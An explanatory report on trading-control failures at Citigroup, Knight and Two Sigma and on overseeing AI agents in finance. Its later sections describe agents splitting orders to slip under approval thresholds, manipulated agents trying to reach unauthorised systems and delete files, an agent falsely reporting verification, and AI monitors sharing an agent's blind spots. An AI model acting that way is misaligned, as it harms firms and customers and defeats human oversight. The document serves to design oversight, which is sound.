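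The trader was the first to recognise the error. At 09:07, a risk screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing quickly, when the trader expected a positive one of just over $1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, about 14 minutes after trading began. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA and the PRA fined it almost £62 million in total. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. The episode became known as the Nordic flash crash, although the FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall.

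### Changes to a model that order limits would miss

Limits on orders offer little protection when someone changes a model so that it makes worse investments through orders of normal size and price. In 2025, the SEC settled such a case with Two Sigma, an American investment firm. Employees had recognised weaknesses in some investment models by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not address them until August 2023.

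One weakness at Two Sigma was that employees could change the settings of live models. Starting in November 2021, one employee who built models changed the settings of 14 live models. These settings affected how closely a model's results followed those of the firm's other models. In June 2022, after someone accidentally overwrote several models' settings, Two Sigma restricted access to certain engineers and required others to request changes in writing, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. The employee then continued by submitting requests, knowing that nobody would seriously review them.

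Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint* reports that some Two Sigma clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Because the gains exceeded the losses, a manager who looked only at the firm's total results might have seen no reason to investigate.

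The changes to Two Sigma's model settings went on for 21 months, so people had time to catch them. The firm had an approval step but no meaningful review. A firm could use software to compare each live model's settings with the last approved version every day, which takes seconds. Before a requested change is approved, a second person who understands the model and does not report to its builder could ask the reason for it and test its effect.

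### Why a trader's approval does not exempt an order

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, imposes special duties on firms that use algorithmic trading, and its technical standards, known as RTS 6, specify the controls. In 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed firms' controls as a follow-up to the Nordic flash crash. It published guidance for national supervisors on 26 February 2026. ESMA (2026) describes this guidance as non-binding, but the underlying rules are binding.

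ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats trading as algorithmic if a computer sets an order's timing, price, quantity or another such detail, even if a trader approves each order. The rules on algorithmic trading do not cover an order if a person sets all of these details and the software only sends the order to an exchange or processes it afterwards. They also do not cover an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, unless an algorithm then carries out the trade.

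Under this approach, a trading firm gains no exemption by having someone click "approve", so it doesn't have the incentive for token review that Britain's rules on automated credit decisions create. The error at Citigroup is a good argument for it, because the trader approved $196 billion of unintended orders even though the value was on the screen.

The controls in MiFID II and RTS 6 matter more because AI-based trading is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although an annual review of the list could change this. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of trading signals from methods such as reinforcement learning and generative AI when they design their limits. These limits apply to orders, so firms could not use them to detect that two learning algorithms had stopped competing. An AI agent that trades also raises questions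 about what it may do before it places an order.

### Limits that software checks before each order

RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control, which are automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market. The table applies them to the pension fund that wants to buy 500,000 shares in pieces of about 200, using invented limits and an assumed share price of £4.

| Control | What it limits | Example |
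|---|---|---|
| Price collar | How far an order's price may be from a reference price | No purchase above £4.20 |
| Maximum order value | The value of an order | No piece above £5,000 |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares in an order | No piece above 1,000 shares |
| Message limit | How many messages the system may send in a given time | No more than five a second |
| Repeated-execution throttle | How often a strategy may run | A stop after 3,000 purchases |

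The effect of a price collar depends on its reference price. Suppose each sale by a faulty algorithm pushes the price down by 0.1%, and the collar blocks orders priced more than 5% below the reference. If the reference is the latest market price, it falls with every sale and the collar may never stop the algorithm. If the reference is the price when the parent order arrived, the collar stops the algorithm after about 50 sales.

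Citigroup had a control of this second type, but its staff loosened it from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review the level again until after the 2022 error. During that error, the control suspended only eight orders. Knight's collar was also tied to the price at the time a parent order arrived, but it did not cover the 212 orders that activated Power Peg, because they had arrived before the market opened.

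#### Checking the total as well as the pieces

At £4 a share, each of the pension fund's 200-share purchases costs £800, well within the limits on order value and volume. If a fault makes the software start again after it has finished, it can buy another 500,000 shares without breaching those limits. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply size limits to both the parent order (the full 500,000 shares) and the child orders (the 200-share purchases), and to check the running total of child orders against the parent. If every purchase goes through in full, the running-total check blocks the 2,501st order.

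That check needs accurate information about what has already traded. At Knight, one part of the system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. A separate check just before orders leave the firm could have compared the shares going out with the shares customers had requested. The SEC cites this comparison as an example of what Knight lacked.

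A broker also needs its own checks on orders that clients send directly to exchanges through its systems. ESMA expects these checks even if the client already has controls, and only the broker may set or change the broker's checks. If a client enters an extra zero in its own limit, the broker can still block the order.

#### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, which have lower thresholds and warn the trader. A firm needs both because a hard block must be set high enough to allow legitimate large trades. The $4 billion basket limit that Citigroup added in London would stop a mistaken $444 billion order, but not a $580 million order from a trader who meant to type $58 million. The $100 million soft block would catch that smaller error if the trader read the warning.

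Traders are less likely to heed warnings that appear often. In November 2020, a pop-up at Citigroup correctly warned a trader that a software change had placed unwanted price limits on a basket. The trader closed it and later said that traders often saw this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that Citigroup did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks.

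ESMA recommends making traders do something active to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, the software could have asked the trader to type the basket's intended dollar value from memory. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have refused to continue because the basket was worth $444 billion. A trader can press "OK" out of habit but has to think about the order to type the right number. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading, so that someone other than the trader can look into them.

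#### Who may change a limit

A hard block offers little protection if the trader can raise the limit. ESMA does not consider a limit to be a hard block if the trading desk can override it. Traders also should not be able to get around the block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Even another person's consent is not enough without a thorough review of the limit, and any change should involve the risk management and compliance functions, whose staff have less to gain from letting a particular trade through.

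Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another business at Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. They did not have the required approval and did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases. The firm already had a written rule requiring approval, but the rule was not enough to prevent the changes. Software could have rejected any change that the risk function had not approved.

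Restrictions on changing limits can cause problems when volatility jumps, because a collar that was sensible in the morning may block normal orders by noon. A firm can prepare by agreeing in advance on a wider collar for volatile markets, who may activate it, and when it expires. With an expiry date, Citigroup's staff would have had to decide in 2020 whether they still needed the 15% level.

### Testing changes, including small ones

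Firms must test an algorithm, trading system or strategy after every material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. ESMA's examples include new rules for choosing prices, a new data supplier, use in another market, a different kill-switch setting and retraining a machine-learning component. Firms must also approve, timestamp and record each change.

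Small adjustments can add up to a material change even if none of them looks important alone. Suppose a firm lets staff raise the setting for how aggressively an algorithm buys by up to 2% without a test. After 20 increases of 2%, the setting is 49% higher than in the last test. Staff who compare each version only with the previous one will never see a change of more than 2%. If they instead compare it with the last tested version and require a new test when the difference exceeds 10%, the fifth increase will trigger one. ESMA warns firms about this risk for all algorithms and repeats the warning for AI. An AI model may have too many settings to compare one by one, so a firm could also run the new version and the last tested version on the same market data and compare their orders.

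A change elsewhere can also make a control fail. The million orders at Citigroup in May 2021 resulted from an attempt to stop one system from repeating checks that another already performed. A software bug also switched off the checks for duplicate orders, volume and price. The fault occurred four months after the change. An external expert later found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had not followed orders through several systems. A test that sent the same order twice through the whole chain could have revealed the missing control.

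RTS 6 also requires stress tests to check that a firm's systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades from the previous six months. A sensible test would include the screens and alarms that people use, because Knight's monitoring tool became inaccurate just when its staff needed it.

### Monitoring and the kill switch

Under RTS 6, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must monitor its trading in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, because the desk's traders report to that person. An IT department does not qualify either, because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. The two sets of monitors should be able to act on different evidence. If both rely on alerts from the same control, both will miss a fault when that control stops working, as happened at Citigroup in May 2021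 when the duplicate check was switched off. A count of outgoing orders would still have risen sharply.

When monitoring staff find a problem, they can remove an algorithm from one market or financial instrument, stop it altogether, or use the kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders at once. The kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have been left with the positions from trades it had already made. If a faulty program is still generating hundreds of orders a second, staff also have to stop or disconnect it to prevent new orders from replacing the cancelled ones.

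The firm should decide in advance who may use the kill switch and what would justify using it. For example, a risk officer might be allowed to stop any algorithm whose orders exceed twice its parent orders, without asking the desk or waiting for a diagnosis. The firm also needs to practise using the switch. A 2018 audit at Citigroup found weaknesses that could have prevented the bank from effectively monitoring the use of its kill switch and the return to normal trading. When a firm uses software from an outside supplier, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent or help.

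### The American rule and the annual review

In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have clearly wrong prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. Knight breached the rule because its overall limits were not connected to the software that sent orders. It paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

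The Market Access Rule also requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. In March 2012, five months before the faulty trading, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that mistakenly said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the error. The larger problem was that when Knight first assessed its controls for the rule, employees mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

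Knight had also learned too little from an earlier error. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

European firms must carry out a similar annual self-assessment. ESMA expects them to explain, article by article, whether they comply with RTS 6. The risk management function is mainly responsible, and senior management must approve the result. This makes it harder to overlook a required control, but a firm could comply with every article on paper and still miss a fault that passes from one system to another. It could reduce that risk by showing which of its controls would stop each past error, including those at other firms. Citigroup's London desk might then have noticed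 that it lacked the basket limit its New York colleagues already had.

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports progress in governance, especially in the quality of self-assessments. Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multifirm review of algorithmic trading controls* adds that these assessments still varied significantly in detail.

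The FCA looked at ten firms, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. Most understood their obligations well, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and the detection of market abuse. It used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Ten firms are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, but Knight and Citigroup had also failed in testing and deployment.

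### What it costs to stop

Stopping trades can leave a firm with a risk that those trades were supposed to remove. Citigroup's trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. If a limit had blocked a correct order for that amount and European shares had then fallen by 2%, Citigroup would have lost about $1.2 million on the part of the risk it had failed to offset. That is far less than the $48 million it lost on the erroneous order, but a limit that is too tight could cause such losses repeatedly.

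Stopping only half of a pair of trades can be worse than stopping both. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority found that the monitoring system did not show which orders belonged together. A control that links such orders could stop or release them as a pair.

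The choice of limit is therefore a trade-off between losses from errors and the cost of wrongful stops. Suppose the algorithm that can send $5 million a second goes wrong once every ten years, and that closing the unwanted positions costs 5% of their value. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3% of the value of the shares it sold. Suppose also that each wrongful stop costs the firm $200,000, and that a $20 million limit causes two a year while a $40 million limit causes one every two years.

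| Limit | Unwanted trades per fault | Yearly cost of faults | Yearly cost of wrongful stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20m | $0.1m | $0.4m | $0.5m |
| $40 million | $40m | $0.2m | $0.1m | $0.3m |
| None; a person stops it after 30 seconds | $150m | $0.75m | – | $0.75m |
| None; a person stops it after 14 minutes | $4.2bn | $21m | – | $21m |

The higher limit is better for this firm, but either is much better than relying on a person who takes as long as the trader at Citigroup did. A firm unsure of the right level should therefore still set a limit, and adjust it as it learns how often the limit blocks legitimate orders. ESMA expects firms to record how often orders trigger their pre-trade controls and to use these figures when revising the controls.

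The table leaves out other investors' losses. At Knight, the faulty orders made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so other investors bought or sold at distorted prices. If a firm counted these losses, it would choose a lower limit. But stopping can also harm other investors, because algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity, as the FCA notes. Suppose one such firm offers to buy shares at £3.99, and the next-best offer is £3.95. If the firm stops trading, someone who sells 1,000 shares receives £40 less. If many firms have similar price collars, a sharp fall could stop them all at once, when investors most want to sell.

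A partial stop can reduce these costs. A firm might block orders that would increase its exposure and allow those that would reduce it, or withdraw one algorithm and leave the others running. To do this safely, the firm needs a record of its positions that does not depend on the faulty system. Knight could not have used its router's data for this, because the router had no record that the customers' orders were complete.

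## How can people oversee AI agents that carry out the whole sequence?

People can oversee an AI agent mainly by limiting what it can access, approving its most consequential actions before they take effect, and checking a sample of its finished work. They can't review everything it does, because it may take hundreds of steps on one task and different steps on the next.

### What an agent adds to a fixed pipeline

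The lending software described so far handles every application in the same order. A lender that wants a person to check incomes can add that check after the software reads the documents and before it estimates the risk, and every application will go through it.

An agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of a user who asks a personal assistant for help baking a chocolate cake that evening. The assistant works out the ingredients, finds sellers, and has everything delivered with a printed recipe, though the user specified none of these steps. A lender's agent might read one applicant's payslips, ask another for a tax return, and copy a third applicant's income from last year's application. A check that runs after the agent reads payslips would miss the third applicant, because the agent read no payslips in that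 case.

Agents also set intermediate goals, which may not be the ones a manager had in mind. If a manager tells an agent to reduce the backlog of incomplete applications, the agent could ask applicants for the missing documents, or it could refuse everyone who hasn't sent them.

The more steps an agent takes, the more chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per application and each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, independently of the others. About 18% of applications would then contain at least one mistake. At 0.5% per step, about 63% would. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, and the agent might correct some itself, but a reviewer would have to find the ones that matter. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each step would need 100 minutes per application, so the lender with 4,000 applications a day would need about 950 reviewers.

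### Where a lender could require approval

Suppose a bakery applies for an £80,000 loan, and the lender gives the whole task to an agent. The table lists the main things the agent might do and a control for each.

| Agent's action | Possible result of a mistake | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the accounts and bank statements | A wrong figure in the file | A program compares the sales in the accounts with the deposits at the bank |
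| Requests a credit file | A search on the wrong person | Access only to the current applicant's file |
| Emails the bakery | A confidential or misleading message that the lender cannot take back | Standard texts, with approval for anything else |
| Recommends terms or a refusal | An unsuitable loan or a wrongful refusal | An underwriter decides with the documents open |
| Sends a binding offer | A commitment the lender may have to honour | Approval of the exact amount, rate and term |
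| Pays out the loan | Money in the wrong account | A second person's approval if the account is new |

The agent may repeat, reorder or skip the earlier actions, but it cannot pay the bakery without using the payment system. The lender should therefore require approval for actions in systems it controls, rather than for the steps it expects the agent to take. If the payment system rejects every request that lacks a valid approval, the control works regardless of what the agent did earlier.

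An approval also has to specify the exact action. Suppose an underwriter approves the loan at 10:00, and at 11:00 the agent receives an email, apparently from the bakery, with a new account number. If the underwriter approved "the bakery loan", the agent can send £80,000 to the new account. If the approval instead names the amount, terms and account, a change to any of them cancels it. An expiry date also helps, because the bakery may lose its largest customer between the approval and the payment.

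A lender can reverse a refusal, so refusals need less protection against irreversible loss, but the applicant bears the harm. A lender that lets the agent issue refusals would normally have to give applicants in the EU and the UK the safeguards for automated decisions.

### Where a fund manager could require approval

In trading, a person can approve the plan and leave the individual orders to software. Suppose a fund manager tells an agent to reduce the fund's exposure to British retailers by £20 million before Friday evening. The agent could do this by selling shares or by buying options that gain value when the shares fall, but the manager may have had only the sale in mind. The manager can rule out the options by allowing the agent only to sell shares the fund already owns, and can also limit sales to £3 million in any one company.

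The agent then proposes to sell £2.5 million of shares in each of eight companies. This is the best point for approval, because the manager can still change everything and has only eight lines to read. Once the manager agrees, an execution algorithm splits each sale into small orders, and hard blocks stop any that are too large or badly priced.

On Wednesday, one retailer publishes poor results and the agent proposes a different plan. If the manager takes two hours to approve it and prices fall by 1% in the meantime, the fund receives £120,000 less for the £12 million of shares still to sell. The manager should therefore decide in advance what the agent does while it waits for approval. It could continue with the old plan, slow down or stop, and the best choice depends on the market.

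An agent could easily get around a threshold for each order, even if nobody designed it to. If the manager has to approve every sale above £1 million, the agent can sell £2.5 million of shares without approval by splitting the sale into three orders of about £833,000. If small orders finish sooner because they don't wait for a person, an agent built to finish quickly will tend to use them. Applying the threshold to the running total since the last approval closes this gap.

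Little is known about how such arrangements work in live trading, and few firms in the British survey used agents to execute trades or planned to. The Financial Stability Board listed algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI in capital markets in its June 2026 draft. But it described systematic trading firms and large asset managers as early adopters of traditional machine learning, for purposes such as choosing portfolios and analysing unusual data. Firms can learn little from their experience with those models about an agent that plans a whole trade.

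### How the Financial Stability Board scales oversight

The Board published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October 2026. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the work, according to the press release for the June draft (FSB, 2026). The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence how supervisors treat financial firms (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

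Under the tenth practice, the intensity of human oversight should depend on how material and risky a use is, and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text. The June draft already contained these five factors. The Board then strengthened its advice on agents, citing feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest and the distinct risks of the technology. CNA reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the draft had already suggested approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, so the change is partly one of emphasis.

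A simplified version of the earlier break-even rule shows how the five factors can affect the value of an approval. If *e* is the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that the approver notices, *L* the loss from a wrong action and *c* the cost of the approver's time, an approval is worth having when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

This leaves out correct actions that the approver wrongly stops. Materiality mostly affects *L*, while autonomy and complexity tend to raise *e*. If 1% of actions are wrong, approvers notice 60% of the wrong ones, and each approval costs £9, the firm should require approval when a mistake would cost more than £1,500. If a more autonomous agent gets 3% of its actions wrong, the threshold falls to £500.

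If approvers can't tell how the agent reached its proposal, they may notice only 20% of mistakes. With a 1% error rate, approval is then worth its cost only when a mistake would cost more than £4,500. A poorly explained system therefore needs more control, but asking people to approve more of its actions is a weak way to provide it. The June draft recommends choosing a more explainable system where appropriate and feasible, or considering compensating controls. For an agent, such a control could be a lower payment limit, which works even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning.

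### Choosing the triggers

Each kind of trigger has its own weakness, so a firm will usually need several.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an action | A loan above £50,000 | The agent splits one loan into two |
| Running total | A sale that takes the total above £1 million | The record of earlier sales is incomplete |
| Type of action | A payment to a new account | Someone has already changed the account in the customer's record |
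| Change of plan | An amount more than 10% above the approved one | Several smaller changes add up |
| Low confidence | An income that the agent is less than 90% sure it read correctly | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Conflicting evidence | An income that does not match the bank deposits | The payslip and the bank statement are both forged |

The low-confidence trigger is the least reliable because it depends on the system under supervision. Shankar, who responded to the draft as an individual, pointed out that one of the Board's examples has a person intervene when the AI's confidence is low. If an agent read an income of £3,200 as £2,300 with 99% confidence, the error would not trigger intervention. Shankar argued that oversight must be independent of the system it oversees, and that the Board's approach lacked this essential criterion. By that standard, comparing the income with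 bank deposits is a better trigger, as long as a separate program makes the comparison.

Another individual respondent, Ramasamy, warned that several low-risk AI components can together produce a high-risk action. One agent might update a customer's address, another issue a new card and a third raise the credit limit. Together, these routine changes could give a fraudster a new card with a high limit. Ramasamy proposed an "action authority envelope", a technically enforced limit on what an agent may do without approval.

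The envelope must also apply to any agents that the first one creates. If an agent that may commit £50,000 starts five helpers and each receives a copy of its limit, the helpers can together commit £250,000. A shared limit prevents this, because every commitment by one helper reduces what remains for the others.

A firm also has to count how many approvals its triggers will produce. Suppose a lender's agents prepare 500 business loans a day, of which 40 exceed £50,000 and 200 exceed £20,000. If each approval takes 15 minutes, reviewing every loan above £50,000 takes ten hours of staff time a day, and reviewing every loan above £20,000 takes 50 hours. Two approvers who each work seven hours a day can comfortably manage the higher threshold. With the lower one, they would have about four minutes per loan, so the extra approvals could make their review of the largest loans worse.

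### Why an agent is not a synthetic employee

In its June draft, the Board suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them. The Board removed this advice from the final text and now tells firms that agents reason differently from people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change suggests that the Board came to see the comparison with employees as misleading.

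Banks can apply some of their personnel controls to AI agents. As with an employee, a bank can give each agent a separate login, restrict what it can open, and name a manager who is responsible. Shankar lists individual identifiers among the draft's measures for agents. These let an investigator see which agent made a payment.

Other controls depend on qualities that people have and agents may lack. A new underwriter told to "clear the backlog by Friday" knows not to do it by refusing every applicant. An employee who works carefully through a six-month trial will probably continue to do so afterwards, but a new tool or a rewritten prompt can change an agent's behaviour overnight. The threat of dismissal also gives an employee a reason to follow the rules. Withdrawing an agent punishes nobody, so responsibility has to stay with the people who chose its goal and limits.

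Copies of an agent share its misunderstandings, so a good evaluation of one copy gives little idea of how much damage 100 copies could do.

### Reviewing rules instead of transactions

A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by letting an agent propose rules but not make individual decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes one of the Board's case studies, in which a bank's agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. Ordinary software can then apply the approved rules in the same way to every payment, so the bank again has a fixed sequence of steps with a known point for human review.

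Testing a proposed rule can take much less work than reviewing each payment it would block. Suppose the agent proposes to block any online purchase above £300 made at night from a shop the customer has never used. An analyst tests the rule on last month's two million card payments and finds that it would have blocked 1,200, of which 300 were fraudulent and 900 were purchases by honest customers. The test might take the analyst two hours. Reviewing the 1,200 payments one by one, at five minutes each, would take 100 hours every month and delay all of them.

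The bank built the agent in three months. It reports that the agent contributed to developing or updating three quarters of its card fraud rules, and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. However, losses could also have fallen because criminals moved to other banks or customers became more careful. Stricter rules can also reduce fraud simply by blocking more payments, so judging the result would require knowing what share of honest purchases the bank blocked.

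Analysts who approve rules one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If the agent proposes 50 rules like the one above and they catch different payments, together they block 60,000 payments a month, or 3% of the total. Each rule may look acceptable while the whole set is far too strict. The analysts therefore need to test every proposed rule together with those already in force. They should also let through a small random share of suspicious but low-value payments, because blocking them all would hide their outcomes, just as refusing loans does.

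A lender could use the same arrangement for credit policy. An agent might find that applicants who changed jobs within the same trade repay as well as those who did not, and propose to stop referring them to an underwriter. Staff could test the change on past loans and check which groups of applicants would gain or lose. The method suits recurring decisions, but it doesn't help with a single large loan to a company with unusual finances, where there is no rule to test and someone has to read the file.

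### Can AI monitor AI?

For agents that do act on individual cases, the Board's June draft accepted that real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as the use of agents spreads, and that another AI agent may sometimes have to help monitor the intermediate steps, according to The Asian Banker. The problem will grow if firms keep moving from AI that recommends actions to AI that takes them, a shift the FCA's Mills Review describes.

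The Global Financial Markets Association makes the industry's case for flexibility in its response to the draft (GFMA, 2026). It wants a principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral approach, and objects to turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. It also welcomes the Board's recognition that not adopting AI can itself create risks. This supports using AI monitors to some extent. If supervisors required a person to read every step, firms could hardly use agents at all, and a bank that relied on people alone might miss frauds or cyberattacks that software would catch.

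The main objection to using an AI monitor is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, 100 of them with a serious error, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors in tests and wrongly flags 2% of the correct tasks. It would miss ten errors a day and pass 288 tasks to people, who could check them in 48 hours of work at ten minutes each.

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from a new form of payslip that both the agent and the monitor misread. The monitor then catches 54 errors and misses 46. Adding a second monitor with the same weakness catches about five more. A simple program that compares incomes with bank deposits might instead catch 70% of the 46, leaving about 14. The firm would not discover the monitor's weakness from its original tests if they contained only errors that the monitor could detect.

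People can estimate how many errors a monitor misses by checking a random sample of the tasks it did not flag. Comparing 100 results a day with the original documents for 20 working days should turn up about two serious errors if the monitor misses ten a day, and about nine if it misses 46. At 15 minutes each, the comparisons take 25 hours of work a day. That is a lot, but it is much less than reading every step would take, and it tests the monitor on real work.

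A firm can make a monitor more independent of the agent by using a model from another supplier, although models trained on similar data may still share errors. It can also give the monitor a record of the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the payments it requested, instead of the agent's own account. If the agent mistakenly reports that it has verified an applicant's income, a monitor that reads only that report cannot detect the mistake. The agent must not be able to change the record or switch the monitor off.

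AI monitors are therefore useful for deciding where people should look, but they are a poor substitute for payment limits or for approval of irreversible actions, which still work when the agent and the monitor are both wrong. GFMA's preference for principles is reasonable as long as the principles require the monitor to be independent of the agent. Otherwise, a firm could use a second copy of the same model as the monitor and still technically meet a very general requirement.

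### Limiting access and stopping an agent

An agent's access can make it dangerous even when its task is minor. DIGIT reports that during tests at a large life insurance company, another of the Board's case studies, people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent that summarises complaints needs permission to read letters, but not to delete them. Without that second permission, a manipulated agent could still write a bad summary, but it could not delete the letters.

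According to PYMNTS, the final guidance warns that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries" and disrupt connected systems. A series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems got around safeguards has added to policymakers' concern. The firm therefore has to enforce an agent's boundaries in the systems themselves, not just in written instructions, and prevent the agent from extending its own permissions.

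Skadden advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI. Each agent's entry could list the person responsible for it, the tools it can use, its limits and how to stop it. Without an inventory, a risk officer who needed to stop every agent with access to payments would first have to find out which agents have that access.

Staff need to stop an agent by withdrawing its access, because a faulty agent may not obey an instruction to stop. They also have to deal with the work it leaves unfinished. If the lender stops its agent after the agent sends the bakery an offer but before the agent records it, an employee may refuse the same application the next day. If the payment and email systems keep their own logs, staff can see what the agent had already done. The fund manager would likewise need to know which of the eight sales were complete before deciding whether to make the remaining sales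 by hand.

A firm can give an agent more freedom gradually. At first, the agent only makes proposals, and staff compare them with their own decisions. If it completes 300 representative tasks without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 40 serious errors a day at the lender with 4,000 daily applications. After 3,000 such tasks, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.1%, or four a day. The firm could then let the agent decide small loans alone but still require staff approval for large ones. If the firm gives the agent a new tool, such as access to the payment system, the agent should go back to only making proposals for the tasks the tool affects.
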